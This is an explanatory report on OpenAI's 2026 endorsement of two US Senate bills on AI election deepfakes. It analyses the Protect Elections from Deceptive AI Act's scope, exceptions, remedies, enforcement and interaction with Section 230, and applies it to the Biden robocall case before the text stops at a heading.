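# OpenAI's 2026 endorsement of two US bills on AI in elections

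## What OpenAI endorsed in May 2026

On 27 May 2026, OpenAI published its plan for the year's elections in a post titled *Election information and safeguards in 2026*. Most of the post is about OpenAI's own products, but four sentences endorse two US Senate bills. The *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025), S. 1213 (the Deceptive AI Act), would ban knowingly distributing certain AI fakes of candidates for federal office. The *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act* (2025), S. 2346 (the Election Administrators Act), would have a federal agency write voluntary guidelines on AI for election offices.

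OpenAI gave the story first to the news site Axios, which ran it the same day as an exclusive, *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections*. The plan was prompted by the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, when Americans would vote for the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, but it also covers elections abroad, particularly Brazil's. There had been some pressure for such a plan. In March, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote to technology companies recommending measures against deceptive election content (Bernard, 2026, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*). Voters were also worried. In a Rainey Center poll that the trade publication Campaigns & Elections cited in *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms*, 62 percent said that "false or misleading content" concerned them most about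 AI in politics.

### Deepfakes, campaign law and the agencies

A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video, made or altered with AI, that falsely appears to show something real. In an election, the obvious example is a candidate appearing to say something they never said. Bernard mentions other fakes that supply "proof" of election fraud or of danger near a polling place. The Deceptive AI Act is mainly about fakes of candidates.

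The bill would add a section to the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971 (FECA), the main US law on campaign money. FECA limits what donors may give to candidates, makes campaigns report what they raise and spend, and requires many political ads to disclose who paid for them. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces it. No more than three of the FEC's six seats may go to one party, and most actions need four votes, so it often deadlocks.

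The Election Administrators Act concerns a different agency with a similar name, the Election Assistance Commission (EAC). States and counties run American elections, and Congress created the EAC in 2002 to help them. It certifies voting equipment, hands out federal grants and publishes advice, but it cannot tell a state how to run an election. In 2024 its members had already voted unanimously to let officials spend federal election funds on countering AI-generated disinformation, according to a release from Senator Susan Collins's office on the Deceptive AI Act, *Senator Collins, Bipartisan Group Introduce Bill to Ban Deceptive AI-Generated Content in Elections*.

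### How a bill becomes law, and what an endorsement adds

After a senator introduces a bill, it goes to the committee that handles its subject, which for election bills is the Committee on Rules and Administration. Most bills get no further. If the committee's chair wants to move a bill forward, the members meet to amend it and vote on it (a "markup"), and a bill that wins the vote goes to the full Senate. There it usually takes 60 of the 100 senators to end debate before a simple majority can pass the bill. The House has to pass the same text. Then the president has to sign it, or two thirds of each chamber have to override a veto. If this doesn't all happen within one two-year Congress, the bill lapses and its sponsors have to start again.

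Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Deceptive AI Act on 31 March 2025 and the Election Administrators Act on 17 July 2025, both with Republican co-sponsors. According to the bill trackers The Lobby News and PolicySoup, neither bill had left committee when OpenAI endorsed them.

An endorsement is a public statement of support, with no legal effect and no formal role in this procedure. OpenAI did not promise in the post to lobby for either bill, spend money on it, or follow its terms before it became law, and the company can withdraw its support at any time.

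An endorsement gives a bill's sponsors a name to cite, preferably at a useful moment. Two weeks before the election post, OpenAI had backed the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on children's use of online services. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (2026) published *Blackburn, Blumenthal Announce OpenAI Endorsement of Kids Online Safety Act* on the day she was to lead a hearing on protecting children online. In *OpenAI endorses bill banning deceptive AI in election ads* (2024), Axios explained that such endorsements earn the company goodwill among lawmakers and a part in the conversations about how a bill will work.

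OpenAI gave up little by endorsing these bills. Bernard observes that neither appears to place any burden on the AI companies whose models produce the fakes, and the bills' texts support this. The ban in the Deceptive AI Act applies to whoever distributes a deepfake, and the Election Administrators Act creates work only for federal agencies.

### "Advance transparency"

OpenAI described the two bills as "legislation that would advance transparency". It said the Deceptive AI Act would add prohibitions on "knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content" about candidates for federal office, where the content serves "federal election activity". It said the Election Administrators Act would require the EAC to issue a report with voluntary guidelines for election offices. OpenAI called these guidelines "especially important" given the increased cyber capabilities of frontier models,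 the most capable AI systems of the day.

The word "transparency" fits neither bill well. A transparency law requires someone to disclose, for instance, who paid for an ad or that a voice in it is synthetic. The Deceptive AI Act would ban people from circulating certain material, and it would require disclosure only as a condition of its exceptions for the news media. Senators had also written a disclosure bill, the AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2024. According to the advocacy group Protect Democracy, it would require disclaimers on federal campaign ads that use substantially AI-altered material. OpenAI did not name that bill in 2024 or 2026. The Election Administrators Act fits the label somewhat better because the EAC would have to publish its report, but the report would consist of advice to officials.

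It would be a stretch to call the transparency label misleading, since OpenAI's own description contains the word "prohibitions". OpenAI most likely used the label because the bills come at the end of the post's passage on watermarks and other marks of origin, and one of the plan's stated aims is to "increase transparency around AI-generated content". Still, Axios repeated the label, reporting that OpenAI was endorsing "transparency legislation to combat deepfakes", while Campaigns & Elections, whose readers are mostly political consultants, described one bill as a ban and the other as a call for voluntary guidelines.

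OpenAI's summary of the Deceptive AI Act is also narrower than the bill. In the bill, "federal election activity" means public communications that name a federal candidate and support or attack a candidate for that office. But the ban would also cover a deepfake of a candidate distributed outside such communications in order to influence an election or raise money.

### The endorsement of May 2024

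OpenAI had endorsed the Deceptive AI Act once before. On 14 May 2024, in an update to *How OpenAI is approaching 2024 worldwide elections*, it backed the version then before the Senate, the *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2023), S. 2770. Axios also broke that story, and reported that OpenAI had never before supported election legislation. The Rules Committee voted the next day to advance the bill and two others on AI and elections, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Senate Rules Committee Reports Election-Related AI Bills Out of Committee* (2024).

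OpenAI described the bill more plainly in 2024. It wrote that the bill "would ban the distribution" of deceptive AI-made sound, pictures and video about federal candidates in political ads, with "important exceptions to protect First Amendment rights". It also listed six senators as sponsors and gave a reason: OpenAI did not want its technology, or any AI technology, "to be used to deceive voters". In 2026, OpenAI described the bill in one sentence and omitted the exceptions, the sponsors and the reason. That sentence improves on the 2024 description by including the requirement that the distributor act "knowingly".

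The bill had barely changed. At the 2024 markup, the committee replaced the original text with a revision that, among other changes, dropped a clause automatically treating any violation as defamation. Klobuchar's 2025 bill has the same operative text as that revision. On 31 July 2024, eleven weeks after the first endorsement, Klobuchar was still asking the full Senate to pass the bill (Congressional Record, 2024). With the Deceptive AI Act, OpenAI was therefore renewing its support for a proposal that had already failed to pass in one Congress.

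OpenAI's support for the Election Administrators Act was new. Senator Amy Klobuchar's office had announced an earlier version of the bill in March 2024, two months before OpenAI's first endorsement, but OpenAI did not mention it in that year's update. The cybersecurity argument OpenAI made for the bill in 2026 may explain the change, because helping the people who defend election systems had by then become a large part of its plan.

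### The rest of the plan

Much of the 2026 plan likewise reworked earlier commitments. CyberScoop, which covers computer security, noted in *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms* that OpenAI had drawn parts of the plan from other announcements, and identified the partnership with the Associated Press (AP) as new. In the month before the 2024 election, ChatGPT gave roughly a million responses directing people with voting questions to an official website, CanIVote.org. That year it also told people who wanted results to check news sources such as the AP. For 2026, OpenAI moved the information into ChatGPT itself. The AP would supply live vote counts for the United States and Brazil, and Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles voting rules with state and local officials, would supply deadlines, polling places and registration requirements.

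OpenAI offered two products to registered makers of voting systems: Codex Security, which finds software flaws and helps fix them, and Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified users access to frontier models for defensive cybersecurity work. State election authorities were to get briefings.

To counter deepfakes, the plan relies mainly on provenance, which is information about where a piece of media came from. OpenAI attaches cryptographically signed data to image files under the C2PA standard. This data can describe an image's origin in some detail but is easily lost, for example when someone takes a screenshot. OpenAI also adds SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google that holds less information but can survive a screenshot. It previewed a public tool that checks an image for both, but the tool can only confirm that an image came from OpenAI's products. A deepfake from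 another company's model would produce no match, and Bernard points out that, by OpenAI's own account, a determined person can remove the marks. OpenAI conceded in the post that provenance tools "aren't a complete solution". In 2024 it relied more on refusing requests. By its estimate, ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for images of the presidential and vice-presidential candidates and President Biden in the month before the election. The 2026 post contains no comparable commitment to refuse images of real people.

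OpenAI also kept political ads off its platform and prohibited "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may still use its tools for tasks such as internal briefings, translation and everyday writing. This is looser than its January 2024 rule, which barred anyone from building applications for political campaigning or lobbying because OpenAI did not yet know how persuasive its tools could be. Allowing these uses also seems to conflict with OpenAI's formal usage policy, which, Bernard notes, still banned "any use for ... political campaigning" in June 2026.

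### After May

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI added an update to the top of the post, saying that the Democracy Works and AP integrations were live and that free access to models for cyber defence now extended to state election authorities as well as voting-system makers. It also described a new safeguard. If a user asked for a picture of election interference, or one that might discourage voting, ChatGPT would now produce a stylised illustration ("cartoonified", in OpenAI's word) so that nobody would mistake it for a photograph.

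That month, researchers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that popular chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but that most could not recognise AI-generated media, even when they had made it themselves. One of the researchers, Ahmed (2026), described the results in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* and credited OpenAI with catching an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets.

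A week after the update, OpenAI started an Election Operations Center, which the press called a "war room". Parks (2026) reported it on 28 October in *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races*. The center brought OpenAI's teams together to watch for misuse and was to run until officials had counted all the votes, according to WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026).

OpenAI named neither bill in the October update, although the May endorsement remained further down the same page. In the remarks on the operations centre that WPXI carried, Josh Lawson, OpenAI's head of civic and strategic risk, discussed voting information and misuse but not legislation. The agenda for the weeks after the midterms that VandeHei and Allen (2026) previewed in *Behind the Curtain* does not include the bills either. It covers safeguards for the most powerful AI systems, data centres, economic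 opportunity and international cooperation. Between May and October, OpenAI endorsed another deepfake bill, the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, as MLex (2026) reported on 24 June in *OpenAI endorses US Defiance Act targeting nonconsensual deepfakes*.

On this evidence, OpenAI endorsed the two election bills once in 2026 and then did nothing further on them. Similarly, in 2024, two weeks after the first endorsement, Makanju (2024), then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, sent Senator Warner a four-page letter on the company's election work that did not mention the bill. But Warner had asked about a voluntary accord among technology companies, so the omission may mean little.

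## What the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would prohibit

The Deceptive AI Act would add one section to FECA. As introduced in the U.S. Senate, it would forbid a "person, political committee, or other entity" to "knowingly distribute materially deceptive AI-generated audio or visual media" either while "carrying out a Federal election activity" or when the media is "of a covered individual" (a candidate for federal office) and the distributor's purpose is to influence an election or raise money. The section also contains definitions, exceptions and remedies. A court would have to decide who distributed the media, whether it meets the definition, what the distributor knew, and whether either situation applies.

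### Who is bound

The ban would apply to nearly everybody. The Federal Election Campaign Act's definition of "person", in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* section for campaign law, includes individuals, partnerships, corporations, trade unions and any other organisation or group. A Senate campaign, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates) and a retired teacher with a Facebook account would all be subject to the same rule. The ban has no minimum budget or audience.

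FECA's definition of "person" excludes the federal government and its agencies. If an agency posted a deepfake of a candidate from its official account, a plaintiff would have to argue that the agency is an "other entity". FECA does not define that phrase, and courts generally allow suits against the government only when a statute clearly permits them.

### What counts as deceptive media

The definition combines a technology test with a test of how a reasonable person would react, and the media has to meet both.

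Under the technology test, an image, audio clip or video must be the product of AI that uses machine learning. The bill lists deep learning, "natural learning processing" (presumably a slip for natural language processing) and other techniques "of similar or greater complexity". The AI must have either inserted new content into an existing recording or generated an inauthentic one, and the result must appear authentic. The definition does not include text, so the bill would not cover fabricated written quotations or chatbot-written posts. It would also not cover fakes made without AI, such as a real video slowed down until the candidate sounds drunk, even though these may fool as many voters as a voice clone. This line will be hard to draw because ordinary editing programs now include machine-learning tools, and the bill does not specify how much of the deception must come from them.

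The other test is how a reasonable person would understand the media after considering "the qualities of the image, audio, or video" and the channel it appears in. The media is deceptive if it would give that person a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" of what it shows than the unaltered original would, or if that person would wrongly believe that it accurately shows someone's appearance, speech or conduct. The comparison with an original suits doctored footage, such as a real speech with one sentence replaced. A wholly synthetic clip has no original, so a court would ask only whether a reasonable person would believe it.

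A campaign could presumably still smooth a candidate's skin or filter out crowd noise because of the word "fundamentally". The mention of the channel should also help comedians, since a clip that might deceive people in a news-style ad might deceive nobody on an account known for impressions. The definition also seems to exclude fakes without people in them. A synthetic picture of smoke rising from an empty polling place, for example, has no original to compare it with and shows nobody's appearance, speech or conduct.

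The bill defines "deceptive AI-generated audio or visual media" but bans only media that is *materially* deceptive, and it does not define "materially". In fraud law, a false statement is material if it would matter to the decision of the person hearing it. A court would probably borrow that test. A deepfake of a candidate confessing to bribery would then clearly be material, but one that makes her crowd look somewhat larger might not be. A court could also decide that "materially" adds nothing to the definition's phrase "fundamentally different", although judges usually try to give every word in a statute some effect. The choice between these readings would matter most for flattering or trivial fakes.

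### What "knowingly distribute" covers

The bill would ban distributing a deepfake but not making one, so someone who cloned a candidate's voice and never shared the file would not violate it. The bill does not define "distribute". The term clearly covers broadcasting, mailing and posting, and it probably covers forwarding a clip to one friend.

The ban would apply for as long as the person shown is a candidate. The heading of the bill's main section includes the phrase "prior to election", but the operative text sets no number of days. Some senators could be covered for most of their six-year term, because senators often start raising money for the next race early.

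"Knowingly" most naturally means that the distributor must know the media is an AI fake. Someone who has doubts about a clip and shares it without checking would then usually not be liable, unless the plaintiff could prove that they had deliberately avoided finding out. The word could in theory refer only to the act of distributing, but then honest mistakes would be violations and the word would add almost nothing, since people rarely distribute things without noticing. The bill does not require any intention to deceive.

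### Deepfakes in advertising

The bill defines "Federal election activity" using only one item from a longer list in FECA, section 301(20)(A)(iii). That item covers a "public communication" that refers to a federal candidate and supports or attacks a candidate for that office, even if it does not ask anyone to vote a particular way. The bill leaves out the rest of the list, which includes voter registration drives and get-out-the-vote work. A name or picture is enough to identify the candidate, and under Federal Election Commission guidance, an unambiguous reference such as "your Congressman" is also enough.

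This part of the ban applies regardless of who the deepfake imitates. An ad attacking a Senate candidate would violate it by using a cloned voice of the candidate's former business partner, or of a film star with no involvement in the race.

It does depend heavily on the meaning of "public communication". FECA's definition covers broadcast, cable and satellite, newspapers, magazines, outdoor advertising, mass mailings, telephone banks and "any other form of general public political advertising". It does not mention the internet, and at first the FEC excluded online communications completely. After a federal court held in *Shays v. Federal Election Commission* that a blanket exclusion was impermissible, the agency brought in paid advertising on other people's websites and nothing else online, as it explained in the Federal Election Commission's *Internet Communications* (2006). The rule has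 since grown somewhat. As of August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public communication* section also covers apps and advertising platforms, and posts that someone pays a platform to promote. Applied to a deepfake, the definitions give these results:

| How the deepfake goes out | Public communication? |
| --- | --- |
| Ad on television, radio or cable | Yes |
| Ad that someone pays to place on another person's website or app | Yes |
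| Social media post that someone pays the platform to promote | Yes |
| Unpaid social media post | No |
| Post on a campaign's own website | No |
| Email to supporters | No |
| More than 500 near-identical phone calls to the public within 30 days | Yes |
| 500 such calls or fewer | No |

The advertising rule therefore doesn't cover unpaid posts, even if ten million people see them. A paid influencer post is a harder case, because the campaign pays the influencer rather than the platform.

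### Deepfakes of candidates

The other part of the ban (the candidate rule) fills most of that gap. It covers a deepfake "of a covered individual", meaning a candidate, that someone distributes to influence an election or solicit funds. It does not require a public communication, so it can apply to unpaid posts, emails and group chat messages. An unpaid post with a deepfake of anyone other than a candidate could not break the ban.

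FECA treats a person as a candidate for federal office once they have raised or spent more than $5,000 on seeking it, or have authorised somebody else who has. The federal offices are president, vice president, senator, representative, and the delegate and resident commissioner seats that represent places such as Puerto Rico in the House. The bill would not protect a politician who is widely expected to run but has not passed that threshold. It also would not ordinarily protect a retiring senator or a second-term president, even if a deepfake of them could affect other people's races.

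The phrase "soliciting funds" may be broader than the sponsors intended. Read literally, it covers an investment scam that uses a deepfake of a House candidate to promote a cryptocurrency. However, a court might limit the phrase to political fundraising because it would be part of a campaign finance law.

It is also not quite clear whether the purpose requirement applies to advertising. In the version introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2023, "with the intent to" came after both situations, following a comma, and so appeared to apply to both. The current bill reverses the order of the situations, drops the comma and puts "for the purpose of" directly after "covered individual", which suggests that only the candidate rule requires a purpose. The Congressional Research Service's neutral summary of the U.S. Senate bill kept the same word order, so it does not resolve the question. The difference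 would seldom matter, since people who pay for ads attacking a candidate nearly always want to influence the election, but it could matter if a lobbying group ran a deepfake ad against a sitting senator to change her vote on a pending bill.

### The exceptions

The bill has two exceptions for news organisations and one for humour.

Broadcasters, including cable and satellite operators and streaming services, may show a deepfake as part of a genuine newscast, interview, documentary or live coverage. They must clearly acknowledge, in a way that an average viewer or listener would notice, that there are "questions about the authenticity" of the material. Newspapers, magazines and online publications that routinely carry news and commentary of general interest may also publish a deepfake, but must state that it does not accurately represent what the candidate said or did. The publications' duty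 looks stricter because an editor has to call the clip false, while a broadcaster only has to raise doubts. The difference may be small in practice, because an editor who isn't yet sure whether a clip is fake does not know that it is, and so would not violate the ban.

Neither news exception covers ads. If a station aired a super PAC's deepfake ad, its only defense would be that it did not know the ad was fake. If the buyer is a candidate, the Communications Act forbids the station to censor the ad, and the bill does not resolve this conflict between the two laws.

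The exceptions also do little for people outside news outlets who debunk deepfakes. A researcher who reposts a clip with the warning "this is fake" knows that it is AI-made and may well hope to affect the election. To defend herself, she would have to argue that the warning stops the clip from deceiving anyone.

The exception for "satire or parody" applies to anyone and requires no label. The bill does not define either word. The plaintiff must establish "the violation", but the bill does not make clear whether that includes proving that a clip is not satire or parody.

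### One clip, changed one fact at a time

Suppose Dana Reyes is running for the US Senate. Two weeks before the election, a man who supports her opponent uses a voice-cloning service to make an audio clip in which Reyes seems to tell donors that she will cut Social Security once elected. He posts it on his own social media account with the caption "Listen to what Reyes tells rich people" and pays nothing to promote it.

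This post breaks the ban. Reyes is a federal candidate, AI generated the audio, a reasonable listener would believe that Reyes said those things, and the lie would matter to voters. The man knows the audio is fake because he made it, and his caption and timing make his purpose fairly obvious. Only the candidate rule applies, because the post is unpaid. If he paid the platform to promote it, the advertising rule would apply too.

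**He adds a label.** The bill has no exemption for AI-made political ads that carry a notice saying they are AI-made, so a label is no defence in itself, but it might take the clip outside the definition. If the audio opens with a voice saying "this is an AI imitation", a reasonable listener would not believe that Reyes is speaking. A note in the caption is less certain to work, because the test refers to the qualities of the audio and the nature of the channel, and a caption is arguably neither. A small "#AI" at the end of a long post might achieve nothing. If he had altered a real recording instead of inventing one, Reyes could also argue that, even with a label, the clip gives listeners a fundamentally different impression of her speech than the original would. A campaign that wants to use AI openly could not know in advance how prominent its label had to be.

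**It is a joke.** If the cloned Reyes promises to replace the Senate with a hot-air balloon, no reasonable person believes it, so the clip is outside the definition even without the exception for satire. The exception matters only for humour realistic enough to fool a reasonable person. The Social Security clip is that realistic, and the man might call it satire of Reyes's closeness to donors. A judge would have to decide whether that is true without guidance from the bill, and would presumably be somewhat suspicious if he first called it satire after her lawyers wrote to him.

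**The speaker is an election official.** Now the man clones the county clerk's voice to announce that voting has moved to Wednesday. The clerk is not a candidate and the post is unpaid, so the ban does not apply. This is probably the bill's most serious omission, because a false voting date can directly cause people to miss the vote. The bill covers false voting information only when it meets one of the candidate tests, for instance if the man clones Reyes's voice to give her supporters the wrong date, or puts the clerk's voice into a paid ad that attacks her. A separate bill would cover the clerk's clip. According to the Office of Senator Merkley's *FAIR Elections Act 119th Summary*, it would ban knowingly distributing false AI-generated content to stop people from voting, including falsehoods about the time and place of an election, and would protect election officials from false AI depictions.

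**Reyes is running for governor.** A governorship is not a federal office, so the bill would not cover the clip, even as a television ad. State law would apply, if the state had a relevant one.

**The sharer believes the clip is real.** A woman who reposts the clip without knowing that it is AI-made has not violated the ban, although the man who made it still has. If Reyes's lawyer sends her proof that it is AI-made and she reposts it again, she would be knowingly distributing it. Whether leaving the old post up would also count depends on what "distribute" means.

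Oddly, the bill could prohibit Reyes's own campaign from cloning her voice, with her permission, for a radio ad in Spanish, a language she doesn't speak. Reasonable listeners would believe they were hearing her, and the campaign would know they weren't. The bill has no exception for consent, so the campaign would have to argue that the deception is not material. Reyes is unlikely to sue her own campaign, but her opponent could file a complaint under FECA.

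### What a candidate could get from a court

Only a covered individual "whose voice or likeness appears in, or who is the subject of" the deepfake could sue under the bill. Voters deceived by the deepfake could not, nor could a film star whose voice was cloned for an ad.

A candidate could ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the distribution, and courts would have to give the case precedence over ordinary ones. This is the remedy that matters when an election is two weeks away, but it would still be slow compared with how quickly material spreads online. Reyes would have to identify the man, who may be anonymous, bring the case and persuade a judge. An injunction normally binds only the defendant and people working with him, so it would not remove copies that strangers had already made.

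She could also sue for "general or special damages". General damages compensate for harm that has no exact dollar value, such as a damaged reputation, and special damages cover particular financial losses, such as the cost of ads correcting the lie. The bill sets no fixed sum per violation, so she would have to prove how much the clip had hurt her, and the value of a lost election would be very hard to establish.

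The court may award reasonable legal fees to "a prevailing party". The phrase normally includes a defendant who wins, so a well-funded campaign might hesitate to sue an ordinary person on weak grounds. But the same sentence opens with "in addition to any damages awarded", and on a strict reading only a plaintiff who wins damages could collect fees. The provision also seems to leave out a candidate who gets an injunction but no money.

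Finally, the plaintiff must prove the violation by "clear and convincing evidence". This standard is considerably higher than the one in most civil cases, where the plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely true than not, but lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Reyes would have to meet it on both what the man knew and whether AI made the clip, which could be difficult if she had only a compressed copy of the audio and he had deleted his files.

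The defamation clause that the Rules Committee dropped in 2024 would have strengthened her position, since the law generally presumes harm in defamation "per se". The current bill preserves "any other available remedy", so she could still sue for defamation in the usual way.

### Whether the FEC could enforce the ban too

The FEC could almost certainly enforce the ban, although the bill does not mention the agency. FECA's enforcement procedure applies to any violation of "this Act", and the ban would be part of that Act. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section lets anyone file a sworn complaint, so people who could not sue under the bill could still start a case at the FEC. Four commissioners must vote that there is reason to believe a violation occurred and, after an investigation, four must vote that there is probable cause. The agency must then try to settle, usually for at least 30 days.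 If that fails, four commissioners can vote to seek an injunction or a civil penalty in court.

The basic penalty is at most $5,000 or the amount of any contribution or expenditure involved, whichever is greater. For a "knowing and willful" violation, which normally means that the person also knew they were breaking the law, the limit rises to $10,000 or twice the amount. A super PAC that spent $200,000 on a deepfake ad could therefore face a penalty of up to $400,000, while the man with his unpaid post would face the flat dollar limit. The FEC raises these statutory amounts with inflation. In the Code of Federal Regulations, for example, a $50,000 limit for a different kind of violation has become $84,852. Knowing and willful violations that involve making expenditures of $25,000 or more in a year also carry up to five years in prison. Critics and supporters who think of the bill as purely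 civil may have overlooked the prison term, since it comes from the existing law the ban would be added to and not from the bill itself.

The bill would let candidates sue, which conflicts with existing law on who can enforce FECA. According to the U.S. Code's *Voting and Elections* title, civil actions by the FEC are "the exclusive civil remedy" for enforcing FECA, with one exception for complainants whom the agency has failed. The agency also claims "exclusive jurisdiction" over civil enforcement in *Enforcing federal campaign finance law*. The bill would not amend the exclusive-remedy provision, though one more sentence would have avoided the conflict. A defendant could therefore argue that a candidate's lawsuit is barred. The argument would probably fail, because courts generally let a later, more specific law prevail over an earlier, general one, and because accepting it would make half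 of the bill pointless.

In any case, the FEC could not act in time to help Reyes. It may not vote on a complaint, except to dismiss it, until the accused has had 15 days to reply, and the man posted his clip 14 days before the election. The exception for disappointed complainants takes even longer. If the FEC does nothing for 120 days, the complainant may sue the agency. If the court rules against the agency and it still fails to act within 30 days, the complainant may sue the violator directly. The film star could sue the man this way, but only long after the election.

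The FEC lost its quorum in the spring of 2025 and could not enforce anything throughout the 2026 campaign. In October 2026, CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reported that the agency had only two members left during what was projected to be the most expensive election cycle on record. Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, put its backlog at over 300 cases, nearly a third of which were close to the five-year limit for bringing them. On 1 December the Senate Rules Committee sent two Republican nominees to the full Senate. If confirmed, they will join two Democrats, and every enforcement decision will have to be unanimous because it needs four votes. The candidate's lawsuit would therefore have been the ban's only working civil enforcement in 2026.

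### What the bill asks of AI developers

The bill would impose no direct obligations on AI developers, as Bernard noted in Tech Policy Press. It would not require them to refuse requests for a candidate's voice, watermark their models' output, keep records or help a victim find out where a clip came from. OpenAI does some of this voluntarily.

A developer would be at risk mainly when it acted as a distributor, for instance by knowingly publishing a deepfake of a candidate on its own feed for political reasons. The bill has no separate liability for helping somebody else break the ban. A voice-cloning service could arguably be said to "distribute" a clip when it delivers the file to a customer, but it would rarely know what the customer meant to do with the clip, and it would not itself be trying to influence an election.

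The ban is also harder to enforce because the bill places no duty on developers. A candidate has to prove that AI made the clip, and provenance data or a watermark would often be the easiest proof, but the bill doesn't require anyone to create either.

### Platforms and Section 230

The bill does not require platforms to look for deepfakes, label them or take them down when a candidate complains. But a social media company is a "person" under FECA, and it arguably distributes what its users post. The candidate rule is unlikely to apply to it, because a company that hosts millions of posts is not hosting any particular one in order to influence an election. The advertising rule is a bigger risk because it may not require any political purpose. If a platform keeps running a paid ad after a candidate proves to it that the ad is a deepfake, it could violate the rule, because it would be distributing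 the ad knowingly.

The platform would invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that generally shields online services from lawsuits over what their users post. Its main clause provides that no "provider or user of an interactive computer service" shall be treated as the publisher or speaker of information from another "information content provider". Holding a platform liable for distributing a user's clip looks very much like treating it as the clip's publisher. Congress could write an exception for election deepfakes, but the Deceptive AI Act does not contain one, and courts are reluctant to find that a new law implicitly overrides an old one. Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, so it would not block a prosecution under FECA.

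The closest precedent is a ruling on AB 2655, a California law that required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. In August 2025, Judge John Mendez ruled that the law violated Section 230, siding with the platforms that had challenged it, Elon Musk's X and the video site Rumble. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reported the plaintiffs' argument that the law treated platforms as publishers of their users' content. California appealed, and X's law firm, Cahill (2026), filed its brief in March 2026. The case is only a partial guide because Section 230 expressly displaces conflicting state laws, while courts must reconcile conflicting federal laws. But if a duty to block deepfakes treats a platform as a publisher, damages for failing to block one probably do too.

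Section 230 also protects users, which could weaken the ban more than its protection for platforms does. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that a woman who had reposted someone else's article online was immune from a defamation claim. If federal courts applied the same reasoning here, a person who reposted the Reyes clip knowing it was fake could argue that someone else provided the information. The campaign of Reyes's opponent could argue the same if it had no part in making the clip. Candidates' lawsuits over online deepfakes would then succeed mainly against the people who created them. Lawsuits over deepfakes distributed by television, radio, post or ordinary phone calls would be unaffected because Section 230 applies only online.

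Section 230's protection is weakest when a platform's own AI helped make the content. The law defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Lawfare considers the case relatively straightforward when a user makes a synthetic image elsewhere and posts it to X, but more difficult when the platform itself generates the disputed output. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) raises a similar question about Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI, which had generated sexual images of people without their consent.

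Courts have started to make this distinction for advertising. In March 2026, the court in *Bouck v. Meta* refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the text of the ads, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. Section 230 did protect Meta in *Suddeth v. Meta*, decided the same month, where the plaintiffs had focused on how its algorithms spread the content. The *Bouck* plaintiffs later lost on other grounds. Under *Bouck*'s reasoning on Section 230, a platform whose ad tools had generated Reyes's voice might lose its immunity, but she would still have to prove that the company knew what its tools had made.

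## How the ban would apply to deepfakes in recent campaigns

The Deceptive AI Act has never been law, so nobody can be certain how a court would apply it to a deepfake. But its text is specific enough to allow some predictions about the many deepfakes that campaigns have released since 2024.

### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's. According to the Associated Press' *New Hampshire Jury Acquits Consultant Behind AI Robocalls Mimicking Biden* (2025), the voice used Biden's catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey." Prosecutors alleged that it also suggested people who voted in the primary could not vote in November. Steven Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, admitted orchestrating the message.

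The candidate rule fits this case well. Biden was a federal candidate, and the call used an AI clone of his voice without warning listeners that it was fake. A false claim that people could lose their vote is clearly material. Kramer might have disputed his purpose, since he said he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI. But he could have done that without calling Democrats two days before a primary and urging them to stay home. The advertising rule is less certain to apply. A mass phone campaign counts as a public communication, but a message telling people not to vote doesn't obviously support or attack a candidate.

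The ban would probably not have applied to anyone else involved. The New Orleans magician who made the recording for Kramer did not send it to voters, and Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, presumably did not know what was in them.

Biden could have won such a lawsuit and still gained almost nothing. The calls were over before his lawyers could have asked for an injunction, and the public learned Kramer's name only about a month later. Damages would have been hard to prove because, as Fortune (2024) reported, Biden won the primary by a wide margin as a write-in candidate.

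Other laws led to large fines over the Biden robocalls. In August 2024 Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, according to WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters* (2024). The next month the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, fined Kramer $6 million, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). The FEC could seek far less under the ban, because its largest penalties depend on the money spent and robocalls are cheap. It could approach the FCC's fine only by treating each call as a separate violation.

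New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression, which carries three and a half to seven years in prison, and for impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him on all charges in June 2025. His lawyers argued that the primary was meaningless because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned it, according to WMUR's *Man found not guilty on all charges at trial over AI robocalls* (2025). That argument would be weaker under FECA, whose definition of an election includes primaries in which voters merely express a preference for a presidential nominee.

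### Chuck Schumer's real words in a fake video

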